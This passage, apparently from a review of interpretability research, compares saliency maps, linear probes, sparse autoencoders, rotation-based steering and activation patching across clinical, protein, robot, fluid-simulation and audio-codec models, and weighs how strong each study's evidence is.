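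To compare the methods, Yeo and colleagues replaced the measurements that each method ranked highest with the patient's nearest other value of the same variable. The scores in the table summarise how much the prediction changed as they replaced more measurements. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real one, and TSR rescales such scores to better account for time.

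| Model | TI-SAE | TSR | Integrated Gradients | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with discrete tokens | 0.086 | 0.063 | 0.060 | 0.002 |
| The same, pretrained | 0.076 | 0.054 | 0.051 | 0.003 |
| HyMaTE | 0.097 | 0.062 | 0.049 | 0.002 |
| BAT | 0.043 | 0.037 | 0.031 | 0.006 |
| STraTS | 0.016 | 0.071 | 0.067 | 0.007 |

Both saliency methods did far better than random choice on every model, so they find measurements that affect the prediction. TI-SAE did better than both on four of the five models, but on STraTS the older methods scored more than four times as high. Yeo and colleagues explain that STraTS mixes information from different variables, whereas TI-SAE requires that information to stay separate. All five models process the same kind of records, so the type of data can't explain TI-SAE's failure on STraTS.

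A saliency map can also look medically sensible without identifying what the model uses. On the pretrained transformer, the measurements chosen by another saliency method, WinIT, agreed better with a standard organ failure score than TI-SAE's did. But replacing WinIT's measurements changed the prediction by only 0.030, compared with 0.076 for TI-SAE's.

### Linear probes

Linear probes need even less adaptation. The analyst only has to choose which vectors to use, such as one per amino acid or one per point on a weather map, and supply labels.

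A high probe score can mean little in robot models. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, studied five vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Probes on the late layers identified the category of prompt, such as an empty or a negated instruction, with over 99% accuracy. But when the researchers told one model, π0.5, not to do a task, it completed the task in 96.7% of 30 attempts, compared with 86.7% for the ordinary instruction. The high probe score is unsurprising because the wording alone distinguishes an empty prompt from a negated one.

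But π0.5 still makes some use of the prompt. An empty prompt reduced its success rate from 91.0% to 31.6% on tasks where the scene suggests the goal, and from 92.6% to 5.8% on tasks where it doesn't.

The probes were more useful as a guide to where to intervene. In π0.5, they recovered the goal better from the part that processes images and language (76.4% accuracy) than from the part that generates movements (62.6%). Grant and colleagues then edited the image-and-language part at the positions where the instruction would normally be. In four of the five models, this restored the right goal without any instruction, while random edits and edits for the wrong task did not. The edits had no effect on the fifth model, OpenVLA-OFT, which has no separate part for images and language.

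*ProtSAE* combines a probe with a sparse autoencoder. It reserves some of the autoencoder's units for concepts from protein annotations and leaves the others free. It trains a classifier to predict each concept from the activations of ESM2-15B, a large protein model, and gives the concept's unit the classifier's direction, rescaled to improve reconstruction. It also builds in known relations between concepts, such as one being a special case of another. When the classifier gives a concept a probability above 50%, the autoencoder raises the value of the concept's unit to at least the average of the free units, so that the concept contributes to the reconstruction.

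The researchers tested how well different methods predict what a protein does. ProtSAE scored 0.797 on AUC, a measure of how well a method ranks proteins with a function above those without it. An ordinary autoencoder that keeps the k largest values scored 0.565, but a linear probe on the model's activations scored 0.751. On AUPR, which combines precision and recall, the probe scored 0.522 and ProtSAE 0.487. ProtSAE scored higher on one of two further measures and tied on the other. The probe is the fairer comparison because the ordinary autoencoder was not trained with the annotations. We should also expect ProtSAE and the probe to score similarly, because the directions of ProtSAE's named units come from what is essentially a linear probe.

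ProtSAE also tested steering on seven concepts by hiding half of the amino acids in a protein and having ESM2-15B fill them in. Steering with the matching unit made the predicted structures more similar to natural proteins with that concept. This is evidence that the units affect the model as their labels suggest. However, the test only compared results before and after steering, so steering along the directions of a plain probe might have worked just as well.

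### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers have reused the basic method for sparse autoencoders with few changes. In *Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained theirs with the code that OpenAI had released for language models. Researchers have had to adapt which vectors the autoencoder receives, how many units it has, and what a unit can represent.

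For the Parkinson's detector, Plantinga and colleagues had recordings of only 208 patients and 52 healthy people, far too few for a large dictionary, so they used 64 units. They gave the autoencoder one vector per recording instead of one per frame, and had it compute whether a unit is active separately from the unit's value, which can be negative. Replacing the original activations with the reconstructions lowered the detector's F1 score by less than two points.

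One unit had a correlation of 0.85 with spectral flux, which measures how quickly the sound changes and tends to be lower in people with Parkinson's disease. This correlation makes the unit easier to understand, but Plantinga and colleagues didn't test whether changing the unit changes the diagnosis. A detector trained directly on acoustic measures such as spectral flux reached an F1 of 66, compared with 81 for the network. The network must therefore use other information as well, or be better at finding the parts of a recording where these measures are informative.

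Yeo and colleagues tested which of their adaptations mattered. Without the restriction to a few variables per unit, the faithfulness score in the table above fell by 58% to 75%. Removing the time windows or the grouping of variables by organ system hardly affected this score, but it made the units much harder to read. The share of a unit's variables that belonged together medically fell from 91.9% to 36.9%. Four doctors gave a sample of 30 unit labels average ratings between 4.07 and 4.40 out of 5. Without the labels, explanations based on the units no longer clearly beat those based on saliency maps. The features' extent in time therefore helps the reader more than it reveals something about the model.

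In robot models, a small change in how autoencoders are trained can have drastic effects. The part of π0.5 that generates movements represents a sequence of 50 actions as 50 tokens. Grant and colleagues trained some autoencoders on each token separately and others on the average of all 50. They then replaced the model's original activations with the autoencoders' reconstructions and ran the robot in simulation.

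| Model | Tasks completed, separate tokens | Tasks completed, averaged tokens |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 81% | 3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 80% | 7% |
| X-VLA | 51% | 80% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 80% | 83% |
| SmolVLA | 67% | 66% |

The averaged autoencoder for π0.5 explained over 95% of the variance in its inputs, yet the robot almost never succeeded. Averaging removes the differences between approaching an object, handling it and finishing the task, and a good reconstruction of the average can't restore them. For OpenVLA-OFT, the collapse in performance disappeared when the researchers added the reconstruction as a residual instead of substituting it for the activations, so the way they inserted it caused part of the collapse.

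An older model, OpenVLA, outputs movements as discrete tokens, and a small error in an autoencoder's reconstruction can make it choose the wrong token. Inserting an autoencoder at any layer except the last reduced its success rate to zero. Inserting reconstructions into GPT-4 made its predictions worse but didn't make it fail completely.

### Steering a flow in time

People usually steer a language model by adding a constant to a feature, scaling it, or holding it at a fixed value. These changes make little sense for a feature that rises and falls in a regular cycle. For example, if a unit's value follows cos ωt, doubling it makes the peaks higher but doesn't change when they occur.

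*Sparse Autoencoders as a Steering Basis for Phase Synchronization* examines this problem in MeshGraphNet, a graph network that predicts how a fluid flows past a cylinder. Vortices form regularly behind the cylinder, and a model can predict them correctly but too early or too late. To shift them in time, the researchers looked for pairs of units that oscillate at the same frequency, a quarter of a cycle apart, like cos ωt and sin ωt. Rotating such a pair by an angle φ turns the first unit's value into

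cos φ cos ωt − sin φ sin ωt = cos(ωt + φ),

which is the same oscillation, moved forward in time. The researchers let φ vary smoothly over 120 frames and optimised it to match a target flow eight frames ahead, about a third of a cycle. They applied the same procedure to the original activations and to their principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. The table gives the share of the error in horizontal velocity that each intervention removed, and negative figures mean that the error grew.

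| Intervention | Whole flow | Region behind the cylinder |
|---|---|---|
| Rotating pairs of autoencoder units | 26.1% | 35.0% |
| Rotating pairs of principal components | 16.0% | 21.0% |
| Rotating pairs of original dimensions | 4.1% | 7.5% |
| Scaling autoencoder units | −118.6% | −81.4% |
| Adding a constant to the units | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Holding the units constant | −494.1% | −149.6% |

Rotation changed the flow in the intended direction, and the sparse autoencoder did better than principal components. The researchers chose the best settings on the same flow used for the final test, but this can't explain the difference, since even the worst of the 15 autoencoder settings removed 21.3% of the error. The autoencoder may have done better partly because it had more pairs to choose from, with about 524,000 possible pairs among its 1,024 units, compared with 8,128 among 128 principal components.

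Scaling probably works better than this result suggests. The researchers optimised the scaling factors, and factors of 1 would have left the error unchanged, so the 118.6% increase in error suggests that the optimisation went wrong. The practical benefit of rotation is also unproven. The target was the model's own prediction shifted by eight frames, so running the model eight steps further would have matched it exactly. The study covers only one flow and one shift. It shows that steering can work in a fluid model if it follows the cycle, but a harder target, such as measurements from a real flow that drifts irregularly, would test whether steering is useful.

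### Changing a speaker's voice

Wang and colleagues tried to change the speaker's apparent gender, age and accent in EnCodec and four other neural audio codecs, which compress and rebuild sound. For each pair of groups, such as women and men, they chose 30 units that were more active for one group and 30 that were more active for the other. To steer speech from one group toward the other, they set the target group's units to a positive value α and the original group's units to −α, changing each unit only where it was already active. They then ran separate classifiers on the rebuilt speech.

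Steering worked most consistently for gender. Steering women's voices towards men's sharply lowered the predicted probability of a female speaker in all five codecs. The reverse worked well in three codecs and less well in EnCodec and DAC. Steering made older speakers sound younger in all five codecs, but steering young speakers towards old age never raised the predicted age above 52, and in EnCodec the predicted age stayed below its starting point. Steering from a North American to a South Asian accent had only a modest effect, and a larger α often didn't strengthen it.

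For comparison, Wang and colleagues also steered 30 randomly chosen units per group, but only in one codec, Mimi. Random units had smaller effects, and hardly any on gender, so the selected units in Mimi do carry information about the speaker. In the other four codecs, some of the shift could come from general damage to the sound. Steering usually made the words harder to recognise and lowered the speech quality, as strong steering of Whisper also did.

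The way they selected units may have contributed to this damage. If a unit is active in r₁ frames per recording for one group and r₂ for the other, its score is

(r₁ − r₂) / (r₁ + r₂ + 100τ),

where τ is the median of r₁ + r₂ over the units that are ever active. Suppose τ is 20. A unit active in 10 frames for women and none for men scores 0.005, while a unit active in 110 frames for women and 90 for men scores 0.009. The score therefore favours units that are active often, even if they are less specific to one group, and such units are more likely to carry information about the words as well. Comparing groups of different speakers was itself a concession to the data, because there is no neutral voice without age or gender to use as a reference.

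### Replaying a robot's activations

Activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a network into another, began as a test for language models. Grant and colleagues extended it to whole robot tasks. They recorded a model's activations during one task, then inserted them at every step as it ran in a different scene with a different instruction. They measured how often the resulting movements were closer to those of the recorded task than to those of the current one.

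The figure was 99.6% for π0.5, 99.8% for X-VLA and 96.4% for OpenVLA-OFT, but only 57.0% for GR00T N1.5 and 52.1% for SmolVLA. These percentages exclude steps at which the two similarities were nearly equal, which made up 60% of the steps for X-VLA. A robot unaffected by the insertion would score close to 0%, and one whose movements resembled neither task would score about 50%. So in SmolVLA the insertion stopped the robot from doing its own task, which it never completed, but did not reliably make it do the other task.

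Grant and colleagues repeated the experiment with π0.5 on a real robot arm. When they inserted activations recorded during one task and instructed the arm to do another, it performed the recorded task in all 26 attempts. When they swapped the two tasks, it did so in 18 of 26. The arm never performed the recorded task in 49 attempts without insertion, and did so once in 48 attempts with random activations of the same size. When the researchers moved the object by 10 to 15 centimetres, the arm still reached for the object's old position in all 50 attempts.

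They conclude that the model stores movements tied to fixed coordinates, and this explains why such robots fail when someone moves an object slightly. The controls are strong evidence that the inserted activations determine the movement, but weaker evidence for this explanation. The insertion replaced the activations for all 50 actions in what appear to be the last two of 18 layers, just before the model outputs its movements. By then, the model may already have used the object's position to plan the movement, so copying the activations would reproduce the movement toward the old position even if earlier layers had located the object correctly. Without the insertion, the arm reached for the object in its new place. Inserting activations at earlier layers would help show where the model stops using the current scene.

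### What a new field can reuse

A researcher who wants to interpret a new kind of model can reuse the training recipe for sparse autoencoders, since it requires only activation vectors. The researcher can also reuse the logic of the causal test, which is to predict what a change to the activations will do, make the change, and compare the result with the results of no change, a random change of the same size, and a simpler method. The robot study included the first two comparisons, and the fluid study included the third.

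Other parts of these methods require knowledge of the field. Researchers have to decide what counts as one token, and for π0.5 that choice determined whether the robot worked. They also need labels from sources such as doctors, protein databases or acoustic software. The intervention also has to suit the geometry of the feature. Adding to a single direction could make a weather forecast for Europe warmer, but delaying a vortex required rotating pairs of units.

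A method's success on text is therefore weak evidence that it will work on a robot or biology model. An autoencoder can score very well on measures often used for text, such as explained variance, and still make a robot fail. A robot's errors can also accumulate, because each movement changes what its camera records next. Even success on one robot model is weak evidence about another, since averaging the tokens ruined π0.5 but improved X-VLA. Before interpreting units in a new robot model, researchers could check that the robot still completes its tasks with the autoencoder's reconstructions inserted.
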